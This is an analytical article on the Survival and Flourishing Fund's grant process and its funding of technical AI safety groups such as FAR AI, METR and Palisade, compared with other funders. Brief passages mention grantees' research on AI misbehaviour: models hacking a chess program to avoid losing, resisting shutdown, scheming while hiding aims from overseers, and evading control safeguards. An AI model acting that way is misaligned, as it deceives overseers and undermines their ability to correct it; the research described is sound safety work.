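# Survival and Flourishing Fund grants to technical AI safety research organizations

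## How the Survival and Flourishing Fund decides and reports its grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because it collects grant applications, recruits people to judge them and publishes their recommendations, while donors supply the money. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him for the main round of 2026. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from Tallinn. A related company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the software for the rounds.

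Technical AI safety research is work on making AI systems safe or measuring their dangers. It includes alignment (getting a system to pursue what its designers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do). Nonprofits do part of this work because AI companies have a commercial stake in the results and some of it has no paying customer. SFF lists these nonprofits alongside policy institutes, biosecurity projects, a longevity foundation and a conference on category theory, and all of them go through the same procedure.

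### From application to recommendation

SFF guarantees consideration in a grant round only to applicants who hold a speculation grant, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. "Speculators", whom Tallinn or an SFF adviser has picked, approve these fast grants all year round, and most groups have the money within a month. When the round ends, SFF subtracts the speculation grant from the recommended amount. If the speculation grant was larger, the group keeps it and gets nothing more. This happened in 2025 to the Center for AI Safety, which had a recommendation of $289,000 and a speculation grant of $433,911.

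Recommenders evaluate the applications in each round, and there were twelve of them in 2025. They must skim every application that holds a speculation grant, but they choose which ones to study closely. They use the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) outlines. Each Recommender sets a marginal utility function for each application, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much money the applicant already has. The Recommenders then discuss the applications and adjust their curves as the round goes on.

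An invented case shows how curves turn into amounts. A Recommender has $300,000 to direct and likes two groups. For group X the value of the next dollar starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $400,000. For group Y it starts at 6 and falls to 0 at $300,000. The first $160,000 goes entirely to X, because up to that point X's next dollar is worth more than 6. From there on the Recommender does best by keeping the two values equal. With x and y in thousands of dollars:

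10 − x/40 = 6 − y/50, where x + y = 300

The solution is about $222,000 for X and $78,000 for Y, and the last dollar to each is worth about 4.4.

The Funder is the donor whose money the round allocates. As Funder, Tallinn similarly sets utility functions for deferring to each Recommender, so a Recommender whose judgment he values more gets more money to direct. The software simulates many ways to delegate the money, and the Funder can still adjust the final amounts.

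This process differs a good deal from a vote because SFF intends it to favor organizations that at least one Recommender is excited about. In the simplified version above, if a second Recommender agrees about X but thinks Y is worthless, Y still gets its $78,000 from the first. SFF warns that the results do not represent the Recommenders' average opinion. Recommenders who strongly object to a recommendation can publicly disendorse it, and SFF then marks it with an asterisk. SFF marked two recommendations this way in 2025.

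To partly offset this, SFF has added the Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator whose curves average those of all the Recommenders, weighted so that each has equal influence. In the invented example, if the average were unweighted, Y's curve would start at 3 instead of 6, and a Synthetic Mean with $300,000 would give Y only about $14,000. The Synthetic Mean favors groups that many Recommenders like over groups with only one or two strong supporters.

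Recommenders also belong to tracks. In 2025, six sat on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track (avoiding concentrations of authority) and three on the Fairness Track (using AI to empower the disempowered). SFF had expected Freedom Track Recommenders to direct $2–4 million, but they directed $13.99 million, much of it to applications not specifically related to freedom. The track named beside an amount is therefore a poor guide to the grant's purpose, though it does indicate which Recommenders wanted the grant.

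### One recommendation taken apart

FAR AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, received a recommendation of $919,000 in 2025. Main Track Recommenders accounted for $63,000 of it, the Freedom Track for $10,000 and the Fairness Track for $170,000. The remaining $676,000, almost three quarters of the total, came from the Synthetic Mean and was nearly a fifth of the $3.58 million that the Synthetic Mean directed in the whole round. Most likely, many Recommenders thought fairly well of FAR AI but few put it at the top.

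Of the same $919,000, $200,000 was an outright grant and $719,000 was a matching pledge, which the Funder pays only if the group raises donations elsewhere. The $200,000 equals the speculation grant that FAR AI already had, so the round itself added no unconditional money. The same is true of the 2025 recommendations for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and for Timaeus, an interpretability group.

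The matching rate, which the applicant chooses from a range of 0.25x to 4x, affects how hard a pledge is to collect. SFF's main grant list omits the rates, but the 2025 announcement includes them. FAR AI chose 0.25x, which means Tallinn gives 25 cents for each outside dollar, with a deadline of 30 September 2026.

| Matching rate | Outside donations needed to collect $719,000 | Donations and pledge together |
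|---|---|---|
| 0.25x (FAR AI's rate) | $2,876,000 | $3,595,000 |
| 0.5x | $1,438,000 | $2,157,000 |
| 1x | $719,000 | $1,438,000 |
| 3x | about $240,000 | about $959,000 |

Of the 29 pledges in the 2025 announcement, 22 are at 1x and only four at 0.25x. Applicants still have a reason to accept a lower rate, because bringing in more outside dollars per pledged dollar gives them a bigger boost in the allocation. SFF explains in *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* that the software first calculates what each group would receive without matching. It then divides the expected value of that money with the outside donations included by the value of the money alone. The result is a "leverage multiplier", and the software multiplies every Recommender's curve for that group by it before allocating the money again. If group Y in the invented case had a multiplier of 1.5, its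 share would rise from $78,000 to about $118,000, and X would receive less.

It is doubtful that the boost reflects money that would not have come otherwise. SFF counts donations that a donor had planned or promised before the pledge, as long as the money arrives between the announcement and the deadline. The donor need not know that the pledge exists. A group already expecting a large foundation grant could therefore collect on a pledge without finding any new supporters, unless it had asked SFF to exclude that foundation. SFF suggests such exclusions to applicants who want to broaden their donor base, but does not require them.

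The remaining rules are fairly permissive:

- Private foundations, large philanthropists and corporations all count as donors. No rule excludes AI companies or their employees, so a gift from either unlocks the pledge on the same terms as any other gift.
- Money from SFF does not count, nor does money that comes directly or indirectly from a Funder of the round. Read literally, this bars grants from Coefficient Giving, which Moskovitz largely funds, from counting toward 2026 pledges, though not toward those of 2025, when Tallinn was the only Funder.
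- A group that misses its target can still collect in proportion to what it raised. The minimum is $10,000 in matching funds per quarter, which at FAR AI's rate takes $40,000 in donations.

### What a line in the list records

SFF's public list shows recommendations, which may not become payments. SFF warns that Tallinn may not finalize some of them if they prove logistically difficult. Pledges are not legally binding, and the Funder makes the final decision on each matching grant. Some recommendations have no funding. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists amounts beyond what Tallinn was paying that SFF hoped other donors would fund.

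When SFF announced its 2025 results, groups had received only $6.15 million of the $34.33 million it had recommended, all through speculation grants. Another $18.42 million in outright grants was still to be paid, and $9.71 million, about 28% of the total, took the form of matching pledges. The small remainder was speculation grants that had not yet arrived. SFF expected total payments to be slightly higher, at $34.92 million, because some speculation grants exceeded the recommendations that followed.

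The list marks pledges with a double dagger. FAR AI's line for 2026 reads "$7,000 +$97,000‡ and $771,000", with Tallinn and Moskovitz as the sources in that order. Tallinn's part is $7,000 outright and a pledge of $97,000, and Moskovitz's is $771,000 outright. Another column names the receiving charity, which is often a fiscal sponsor because SFF will not recommend money to an individual researcher who lacks one. No column shows how much of a pledge a group later collected, so the sum of a group's lines is the most it was promised, which may be well above what it received.

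Round totals require the same care. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* covers the years to 2024, and later announcements cover the years after that.

| Round | Total distributed or expected ($ million) | SFF's estimate beforehand ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, fourth quarter | 2.01 | 1–2 |
| 2020, first half | 1.82 | 0.8–1.5 |
| 2020, second half | 3.63 | 2.5–3 |
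| 2021, first half | 9.76 | 9–10 |
| 2021, second half | 9.61 | 8–12 |
| 2022, first half | 8.06 | 5–10 |
| 2022, second half | 10 | 8 |
| 2023, first half | 21 | 10 |
| 2023, second half | 21.29 | 9–21 |
| 2024, main round | 19.86 | 5–15 |
| 2024, hardware safeguards for AI | 4.1 | 1–4 |
| 2025 | 34.92 | 10–20 |
| 2026, main round | 63.64 | 14–28 |

Every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded its estimate, so the estimates are better treated as minimums. Funding has not grown steadily. The two 2023 rounds totaled $42.29 million, more than either 2024 or 2025, although $9.62 million of that came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate program whose grants SFF included at Tallinn's request.

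Much of the 2026 increase came from Moskovitz, although SFF named only Tallinn as Funder when it invited applications for that round. As of 21 November 2026, the list's 2026 entries total about $63.1 million, close to the announced $63.64 million. Moskovitz accounts for about $29 million of this, or 46%. Tallinn's share is about $25.1 million outright plus all of the pledges, about $9 million. His share alone would have exceeded the top of the estimate. SFF expected to pay out the main-round money between its September announcement and the end of 2026, so some of the announced total may not have been paid yet. Tallinn and Moskovitz have also funded Lightcone Commons, which uses the same S-Process but is a separate scheme with its own rounds, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026).

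### Recommenders with a stake in the outcome

SFF looks for Recommenders who know the field, and these people often work for groups that apply. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000 in that round, one of the largest.

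The breakdown by track makes self-dealing look unlikely. Only $46,000 of MIRI's money, about 3%, came from the Main Track, where four other Recommenders could have directed it. The other $1,561,000 came from the Freedom Track and nothing came from the Synthetic Mean, as one would expect if a few people strongly favored MIRI and the rest did not. Most of the total, $1,392,000, was a matching pledge at 1x, so MIRI had to raise the same amount from other donors by the end of 2025.

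In an earlier SFF round, Recommenders declared their conflicts of interest after looking through the applications, then voted on the declarations at their first meeting. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion, and could not direct money to it. This put the applicant at little disadvantage, since any other Recommender who liked it could make up the difference. SFF's 2025 announcement does not set out conflict rules, so it is only a reasonable guess that the same ones applied.

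Such rules stop people from funding their own employer directly, but they do less to limit influence among colleagues who spend months discussing the same applications, or to keep money from reaching an employer indirectly. For example, MIRI was one of two receiving charities for the Eisenstat Research Program, whose 2025 recommendation of $593,000 included $251,000 from the Main Track. MIRI's half of that money is for the program, not MIRI's own work, but a rule based only on the applicant's name would miss the connection.

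Outsiders also have trouble checking who recommended what, because SFF publishes amounts by track and not by person, and three of the twelve Recommenders in 2025 were anonymous, including one of the three on the Freedom Track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows that the other two, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had sat on the same track the year before, so turnover among Recommenders is only partial. Recommenders may publish their own curves, with anonymous colleagues' names removed, but they don't have to.

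## What technical AI safety groups have received

SFF does not sort its grants by field and usually lists their purpose only as "General support", so working out how much has gone to technical research requires judging which recipients do any. The table below covers the main groups that mainly do technical safety research. FAR AI has the largest total, at about $6.26 million, followed by METR at about $6.2 million. These totals include matching pledges. If neither group collected any of those, the totals would be $5.44 million for FAR AI and $4.35 million for METR.

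The amounts are in thousands of dollars and come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list. Brackets show how much of an amount was a pledge.

| Group | 2022 H1 | 2022 H2 | 2023 H1 | 2023 H2 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | – | 524 | 3,091 | 464 | 383 | 919 (719‡) | 875 (97‡) | 6,256 |
| METR | – | – | 3,247 | – | 204 | 548 (428‡) | 2,201 (1,426‡) | 6,200 |
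| Palisade Research | – | – | – | 370 | 586 | 1,133 (1,123‡) | 1,842 | 3,931 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | 425 | – | – | 58 | 64 | 706 (306‡) | 1,580 (228‡) | 2,833 |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | – | 2,179 | – | – | 197 | – | – | 2,376 |
| Redwood Research | 1,274 | – | 1,098 | – | – | – | – | 2,372 |
| Timaeus | – | – | – | 455 | 343 | 276 (206‡) | 829 (316‡) | 1,903 |
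| Apollo Research | – | – | – | 643 | 251 | – | 315 | 1,209 |
| Simplex | – | – | – | – | 74 | – | 647 | 721 |
| Decode Research | – | – | – | – | 133 | – | – | 133 |

METR's 2023 grant was made when it was still ARC's evaluations team, and the ARC row covers the rest of ARC. A dash means only that the list has no recommendation. Redwood has not appeared on the list since early 2023, but the list does not show whether it applied and was turned down or never applied.

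### What the groups study

FAR AI takes on safety projects that are too large for academics and too unprofitable for companies. FAR AI (2023) reported that its researchers had found vulnerabilities in Go programs that play at superhuman level, developed algorithms that learn human values from less data, and devised new ways to evaluate models. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) lists 13 academic papers, events that reached more than 160 machine learning experts, and a co-working space with 40 members. A general grant to FAR AI helps pay for the events and co-working space as well as the research.

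When METR was ARC's evaluations team, its tests for dangerous capabilities were also meant to produce measurements that AI companies could base commitments on, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2023 Grants*. Palisade Research has tested whether models will hack a chess program to avoid losing and whether they resist being shut down. It aims much of this work at policymakers and the public, so it is closer to advocacy than METR is, but it bases its arguments on experiments.

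In 2023, Redwood Research worked on alignment techniques that might still work for systems more capable than people, and ran a co-working space. It has since become better known for AI control, meaning safeguards intended to work even if a model tries to get around them. ARC does theoretical alignment research, and ACS studies how AI systems and people behave when many of them interact.

Three of the groups work on interpretability. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to study how structure forms inside a model during training. Simplex looks for the internal picture of the world that a model builds to predict text. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where researchers can explore features found inside models.

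Apollo Research studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and hides this from the people overseeing it. Its questions include whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against such preferences will fail, according to its *Apollo Update May 2026*.

### Hard cases

Apollo Research (2026), formerly a nonprofit project, announced in January 2026 that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It had raised money from investors and was building tools to monitor AI coding agents, but it expected philanthropy to keep funding some of its governance work and research.

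SFF's two earlier grants to Apollo were for general support, but its 2026 grant reflects the change: it is for "AI scheming and governance work", which leaves out the product business. That description does not separate research from policy, and Apollo planned to open a Washington office in June 2026. Counting the whole $315,000 as technical therefore overstates the research somewhat, though the amount is too small to matter much to any total.

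The table omits the Center for AI Safety, which is harder to classify. It publishes technical research, but the Future of Life Institute's *Center for AI Safety, Inc* (2023) describes its purpose as giving policymakers, business leaders and the wider world the means to manage AI risk. Its grants total about $4.2 million, which would put it third in the table. They include $300,000 in 2024 for analysis relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that handles export controls. The Center's separate Action Fund, which does advocacy, has received another $3.8 million. Even without the Action Fund, the Center does a mix of technical and other work, and its grants are mostly general.

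MATS trains researchers. Bergal (2023), in *April 2023*, described its forerunner as an eight-week program that pairs promising alignment researchers with mentors. Its scholars produce research, but SFF's money pays for training, and most of the benefit comes later and at other organizations. The list shows about $1.37 million for MATS and its London branch between 2023 and 2025, and nothing in 2026. That total is probably too low, because the list shows $345,000 for the main program in the second half of 2023, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recorded an $885,000 speculation grant that replaced the smaller recommendation.

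MIRI would have counted as a technical group a few years ago, when it worked mainly on the mathematics of alignment. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. SFF lists $2.54 million for MIRI since 2020, about 65% of it in 2024 and 2025, when MIRI's main aim was to change policy. SFF lists no grant to MIRI for 2026.

### Mistakes to avoid when adding up the list

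The fund's 2024 list names FAR AI, Inc. as the receiving charity for two grants. One is $383,000 for FAR AI itself. The other is $580,000 for the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West. FAR AI received that money on the Forum's behalf. Adding up the receiving-charity column therefore gives $963,000 for FAR AI that year, two and a half times the amount granted to FAR AI itself.

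A grant's receiving charity can differ from the organization it funds. MIRI is listed as the receiving charity for $851,000 in 2026, all of it for AI Impacts and the Eisenstat Research Program. Timaeus received its first two grants, totaling $798,000, through a fiscal sponsor called Ashgro, so searching the charity column for Timaeus would miss more than 40% of its money. Adding up grants by organization is safer, but even that requires knowing that METR used to be part of ARC.

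The source column can also omit a funder. For the first half of 2023 it lists only Tallinn, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) names two Funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and makes grants. The Institute published its own amounts that July: $1,858,000 for FAR AI (*FAR AI, Inc*, 2023), $1,401,000 for the Alignment Research Center (*Alignment Research Center*, 2023) and $500,000 for Redwood Research (*Redwood Research Group, Inc*, 2023).

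These sums are almost certainly included in SFF's figures, because the Institute's grant to the Center for AI Safety was $22,000, exactly the amount SFF lists for the Center in that round. If they are included, the Institute supplied about half of the $7.44 million that FAR AI, METR and Redwood received in their best round, and Tallinn contributed about $1.23 million of FAR AI's $3,091,000.

However, SFF's list omits some of Tallinn's money from the second half of 2023, because it includes only the second of Lightspeed Grants' two installments. In the first, FAR AI received $411,600, Apollo $239,500 and Palisade $195,500, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding these amounts raises FAR AI's total to about $6.67 million, Apollo's to $1.45 million and Palisade's to $4.13 million.

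Palisade's 2025 pledge also differs between the list ($1,123,000) and the round's announcement ($928,000). The most likely reason is that $195,000 of its speculation grant was itself conditional on matching. The Survival and Flourishing Fund counted $880,000 in such speculation grants across the round.

### Swings between rounds

METR's funding fell 94%, from $3,247,000 in early 2023 to $204,000 in 2024, and was back above $2 million in 2026. FAR AI's recommendation fell 85% between the two rounds of 2023, or 72% if the missing Lightspeed money is included. ARC's funding fell from $2,179,000 to $197,000. Simplex received $74,000 in 2024, nothing in 2025 and $647,000 in 2026. Of the groups with more than two grants, only Palisade has received more each time.

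FAR AI and METR together fell from $6.34 million in early 2023 to $587,000 in the main round of 2024, even though the 2024 round was almost as large. More recipients shared the money in 2024. The 2023 announcement has 30 lines and the 2024 one has about 80, so the average amount per line fell from roughly $700,000 to $250,000. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (2025), Tallinn complained that SFF's funds were "getting ridiculously contested" and urged applicants to raise money more widely.

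Some of the drop was probably intentional. The S-Process accounts for the money a group already has, so a group with $3 million from a recent round should expect less from the next. In late 2023, SFF factored the Lightspeed amounts into its own round to avoid overfunding anyone who had applied to both. A small grant after a large one may therefore mean that the group had enough money for the time being, and it would be a mistake to treat METR's 2024 amount as a judgment of its work.

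Grants seem to depend heavily on who is judging. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), FAR AI received $313,000 through Main Track Recommenders and $37,000 through the Synthetic Mean in 2024. In 2025 the Synthetic Mean was its main source. Timaeus got all of its 2024 SFF money from the Main Track. In 2025 it got $80,000 from that track, and $195,000 from the Freedom Track made up most of the difference. SFF named three of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2024 and four of the six in 2025, and no name appears in both years. The anonymous members may overlap, but a group that had persuaded the 2024 panel probably had to persuade many new members in 2025.

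### The technical share of each round

An estimate of how much of a round goes to technical research has to include small theoretical projects as well as the better-known groups. Most of the small projects work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them. They include Dovetail, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), the Eisenstat Research Program, and research led by James Payor, John Wentworth and David Lorell. Amounts are again in thousands of dollars and include pledges.

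| Recipient | 2025 | 2026 | Moskovitz's part of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI | 919 | 875 | 771 |
| METR | 548 | 2,201 | 0 |
| Palisade Research | 1,133 | 1,842 | 1,360 |
| ACS | 706 | 1,580 | 622 |
| Timaeus | 276 | 829 | 144 |
| Apollo Research | – | 315 | 306 |
| Simplex | – | 647 | 397 |
| Dovetail | – | 1,019 | 1,000 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | 593 | 500 | 435 |
| AFFINE | 244 | 203 | 166 |
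| James Payor | 202 | 207 | 198 |
| John Wentworth | 258 | – | – |
| David Lorell | 230 | – | – |
| CORAL | 140 | – | – |
| Total | 5,249 | 10,218 | 5,399 |
| Share of the round | 15% | 16% | |

Theoretical work has received a surprisingly large share of the funding. The agent foundations projects and individual researchers received nearly a third of the 2025 technical money. The Eisenstat program received more than METR that year, and Dovetail received more than FAR AI in 2026.

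By one estimate, about 86% of the 2025 round, or $29.4 million, went to AI work of all kinds. On that estimate, technical research received less than a fifth of SFF's AI money. Most of the rest went to policy, advocacy, forecasting, journalism and training new people. Two of these recipients, the AI Futures Project (which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario) and the AI Policy Institute, received $3.67 million between them, compared with $2.88 million for FAR AI, METR, Palisade and Timaeus combined.

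How steady the share looks depends on which organizations are counted. If the count included MIRI, MATS, the Center for AI Safety and PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, the share would be 25% in 2025 and 18% in 2026. The drop is mainly because MIRI and MATS have no grants listed for 2026. Without those four groups, the 2026 share is 16%, but it would be 19% if all of the $1,847,000 that the AI Alignment Foundation received that year for "General support" paid for research. The count also excludes hardware security, although some of it is technical by any ordinary meaning, such as TamperSec's work on protecting model weights and verifying how AI is used, which received $598,000 in 2026. The list does not allow an estimate much more precise than 15–25%.

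Technical groups' share of the money varied more in earlier rounds. In the first half of 2023, METR, FAR AI and Redwood alone received about 35%. In 2024, the ten most clearly technical recipients (FAR AI, METR, Palisade, Timaeus, Apollo, ARC, Decode, Simplex, ACS and the Eisenstat program) received about $2.3 million, or 12%. That figure excludes the largest grant on the whole list, $4 million that year for "Safe AI for Humanity" at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The grant came through SFF's Initiative Committee, which works outside the S-Process. If most of it paid for technical work, Mila received more for such work in 2024 than the ten groups combined received from the round.

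Recommended funding for technical groups doubled from 2025 to 2026, and a smaller share of it depended on matching donations. Matching pledges fell from 53% of these groups' recommendations to 20%. The 2025 share was higher than the 28% for the round as a whole, perhaps because established research groups felt more confident of finding other donors. Money without a matching condition more than tripled, from about $2.5 million to $8.2 million.

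Moskovitz supplied nearly all of that increase. His $5.4 million, all of it outright, was 53% of the 2026 technical total and about two thirds of what went to groups other than METR. METR's $2,201,000 came entirely from Tallinn, including $1,426,000 as a pledge. Tallinn's outright grants to technical groups rose only from $2.5 million to $2.8 million, and his total including pledges fell from $5.2 million to $4.8 million. His very small outright grant to FAR AI does not necessarily reflect a low opinion of the group, since Moskovitz's much larger grant reduced the value of adding more.

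## How the grants compare with other funding

SFF can look like a major funder or a minor one, depending on the measure. A funder's total giving indicates what it can do for the whole field, the size of its typical grant determines what kind of project it suits, and a grant's share of the recipient's budget indicates how much the recipient depends on it. A funder that gives little in total can still provide a large share of a recipient's budget. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialized in small and speculative projects, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. SFF expected to pay out as much in 2025 alone. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was only about $43,000, but that could be most of a year's income for a researcher trying out an idea full time.

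### Totals and typical grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025. That is nearly 30 times SFF's total for the year, but it covers about a dozen causes, of which AI safety is only one.

Coefficient has promised about $225 million to three technical groups: $160 million to Resolution, a reported $36 million to Redwood Research and $28.7 million to FAR AI. That is more than the total of all SFF's rounds since 2019, which come to about $210 million across every cause. Roughly $29 million of SFF's total is from Moskovitz, who is also one of Coefficient's two main donors, so some of the difference between the funders is in who picks the grants, not whose money it is.

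| Funder | Total | Period | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | over $4 billion, all causes | founding to 2025 | about $1.5 million |
| SFF | about $210 million, all causes | 2019–2026 | about $550,000 (2026) |
| Long-Term Future Fund | just under $35 million | 2017–2026 | about $43,000 |
| AI Safety Fund | over $10 million | since late 2023 | about $450,000 (one cohort) |

The first row is a rough average, calculated by dividing the total that Coefficient Giving (2025) announced by the roughly 2,600 grants in a public copy of its records. Very large grants outside AI raise this average. SFF's average is also higher than what most of its recipients get. The median of its 115 entries for 2026 is about $330,000, and the median for technical groups is $829,000.

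The AI Safety Fund is the closest thing to a joint fund of the AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, paid into the fund alongside philanthropic donors. These donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, who is also SFF's main donor. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, that shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, and FAR AI to study the gap between attacks on language models and the defenses against them.

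Grants from the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund are about as large as SFF's, but each pays for one named project. The Forum took over management of the fund after its previous manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on similarly narrow projects. The whole fund is about as large as the total SFF recommended for technical groups in 2026.

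SFF has given the Long-Term Future Fund at least $2.8 million since 2021, so SFF's money has also supported individual researchers who are not on its list of grantees. EA Funds is replacing that fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a seed grant of about $1 million and will mostly make grants below $150,000.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and critic who has spent years mapping groups concerned with AI risk, traced more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn (Fortune, 2025). In October 2026 she put the figure at $2.88 billion and attributed about 71% of it, or $2 billion, to Coefficient. This total combines past and projected spending, and her mapping includes groups that campaign for regulation, so it is a poor guide to the budget for technical research. It is consistent with other evidence that Coefficient is the largest funder.

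### What the largest grants cover

Resolution, formerly Sequent, is a nonprofit that wants to use AI systems to speed up alignment theory and to test the results in experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base alone is more than ten times what SFF recommended for all technical groups in 2026. The announcement does not give the number of years the grant covers, so the yearly amount cannot be calculated. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now.

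The term of Redwood's $36 million grant, which Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported, is also unclear. If it ran for three years it would be worth $12 million a year. Several earlier grants do have stated terms:

| Recipient and purpose | Amount | Term | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, general support | $10.7 million | 18 months | $7.1 million |
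| Alignment Research Center (ARC), general support, 2022 | $1.25 million | 2 years | $0.6 million |
| FAR AI, events and outreach, 2024 | $1.8 million | 2 years | $0.9 million |
| FAR AI, co-working space, 2024 | $1.7 million | 3 years | $0.6 million |
| FAR AI, research team and new programs, 2025 | $28.7 million | 3 years | $9.6 million |

SFF usually makes a new recommendation each year, and a group cannot count on the next one. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, which reproduces Coefficient's description of its 2025 grant, says the grant covers more technical staff, an internship and fellowship program and a governance team. With three years' funding from Coefficient, FAR AI can hire people in a way that it could not with SFF's $919,000 for 2025, most of which was a matching pledge.

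Coefficient has not always been the bigger funder. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* records $1.25 million from Coefficient to ARC over two years. Between late 2022 and early 2023, SFF recommended $5.4 million for ARC and its evaluations team, now METR, more than four times as much.

Resolution suggested that the OpenAI Foundation might soon bring much more money into the field.

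### Shares of recipients' budgets

US nonprofits file yearly accounts with the tax authorities, so SFF's grants can be compared with a group's income and spending. The figures for FAR AI below come from Siviq, a website that summarizes these filings, and those for METR come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

| Group and year | SFF recommendations | Revenue | Spending | SFF as share of revenue | SFF as share of spending |
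|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAR AI, 2023 | $3,555,000 | $8.08 million | $2.80 million | 44% | 127% |
| FAR AI, 2024 | $383,000 | $24.29 million | $8.60 million | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| METR, 2024 | $204,000 | $13.64 million | $8.23 million | 1.5% | 2.5% |

SFF supplied almost half of FAR AI's income in 2023 but very little of it in 2024. SFF's recommendation fell by nearly 90%, while FAR AI's revenue tripled. Because of that revenue growth, SFF's share would have fallen to about 15% even if it had repeated its 2023 amount.

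The 2023 share may be too high. It includes money that probably came from the Future of Life Institute, and without that money Tallinn's share of FAR AI's revenue was about 21%. Some of the late-2023 money may also have arrived in 2024. The 2024 row leaves out $580,000 that FAR AI received for the Safe AI Forum. FAR AI's accounts probably include that money, since they list the salary of a director for a sponsored project. Adding it raises SFF's share of 2024 revenue to 4%.

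METR's 2024 figures are also hard to interpret. Its year-end net assets equaled its surplus for the year, $5,404,631, so it started the year with no net assets on its own books. Some of its income may therefore have been money transferred from ARC, including whatever remained of SFF's 2023 grant. A related organization, presumably ARC, also paid six of the people listed, so the team probably cost more than METR itself spent.

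None of these recommendations included a pledge. FAR AI's latest posted filing is for 2024, as *We are committed to transparency* shows, so the best that can be done for later rounds is to compare them with 2024 spending:

| Group and round | With pledges | Without pledges |
|---|---|---|
| FAR AI, 2025 | 11% | 2% |
| FAR AI, 2026 | 10% | 9% |
| METR, 2025 | 7% | 1.5% |
| METR, 2026 | 27% | 9% |

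These percentages are probably too high, since FAR AI, at least, planned to double its research staff in 2026. Still, the 2026 grant recommendation for METR is a significant share of its budget unless that budget has grown several times over.

Information about the groups' other donors is incomplete. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR AI described its principal supporters in 2025 as a diverse group and named them as Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, SFF, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a research center at Georgetown University) and the AI Safety Fund. But Coefficient's $28.7 million equals 96% of $30 million, so the other four together gave very little by comparison unless the total was much higher.

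Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists $31.5 million in grants to FAR AI between 2022 and 2025, including $14.6 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $10.8 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both run donor-advised funds, in which donors recommend grants but tax records name the organization running the fund as the giver. SFF has such a fund at the Silicon Valley foundation. Even if everything SFF recommended for FAR AI up to 2024 had gone through that fund, about half of the foundation's $10.8 million would have come from other donors, whom the tax records don't name.

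METR's donors are harder to trace because charities' public filings leave out most contributors' names. One large source is the Audacious Project, which pools big donations and is run by the conference organization TED. It announced support for METR in 2024.

### The case for a smaller funder

SFF may matter more than its total funding suggests, and the strongest reason to think so is that large grants go to organizations that already exist. EA Funds argues that most new groups start with small grants, that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project runs at all, and that many institutions don't make grants that small. On this view, an early funder gets some of the credit for everything the group later does with other people's money. Most of these early grants achieve little, so a few successes have to justify the rest.

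This argument needs SFF to have been early, and the record is mixed.

Open Philanthropy was already supporting Redwood Research in 2021, before SFF's first listed grant to it, $1,274,000 in the first half of 2022. Open Philanthropy's next grant was more than eight times as large. SFF helped a young organization grow, but it did not find Redwood before other funders did or keep it from closing.

Apollo Research started in 2023 and received about $880,000 from Tallinn within roughly its first year. SFF was therefore an early and substantial funder, though it may not have been the first.

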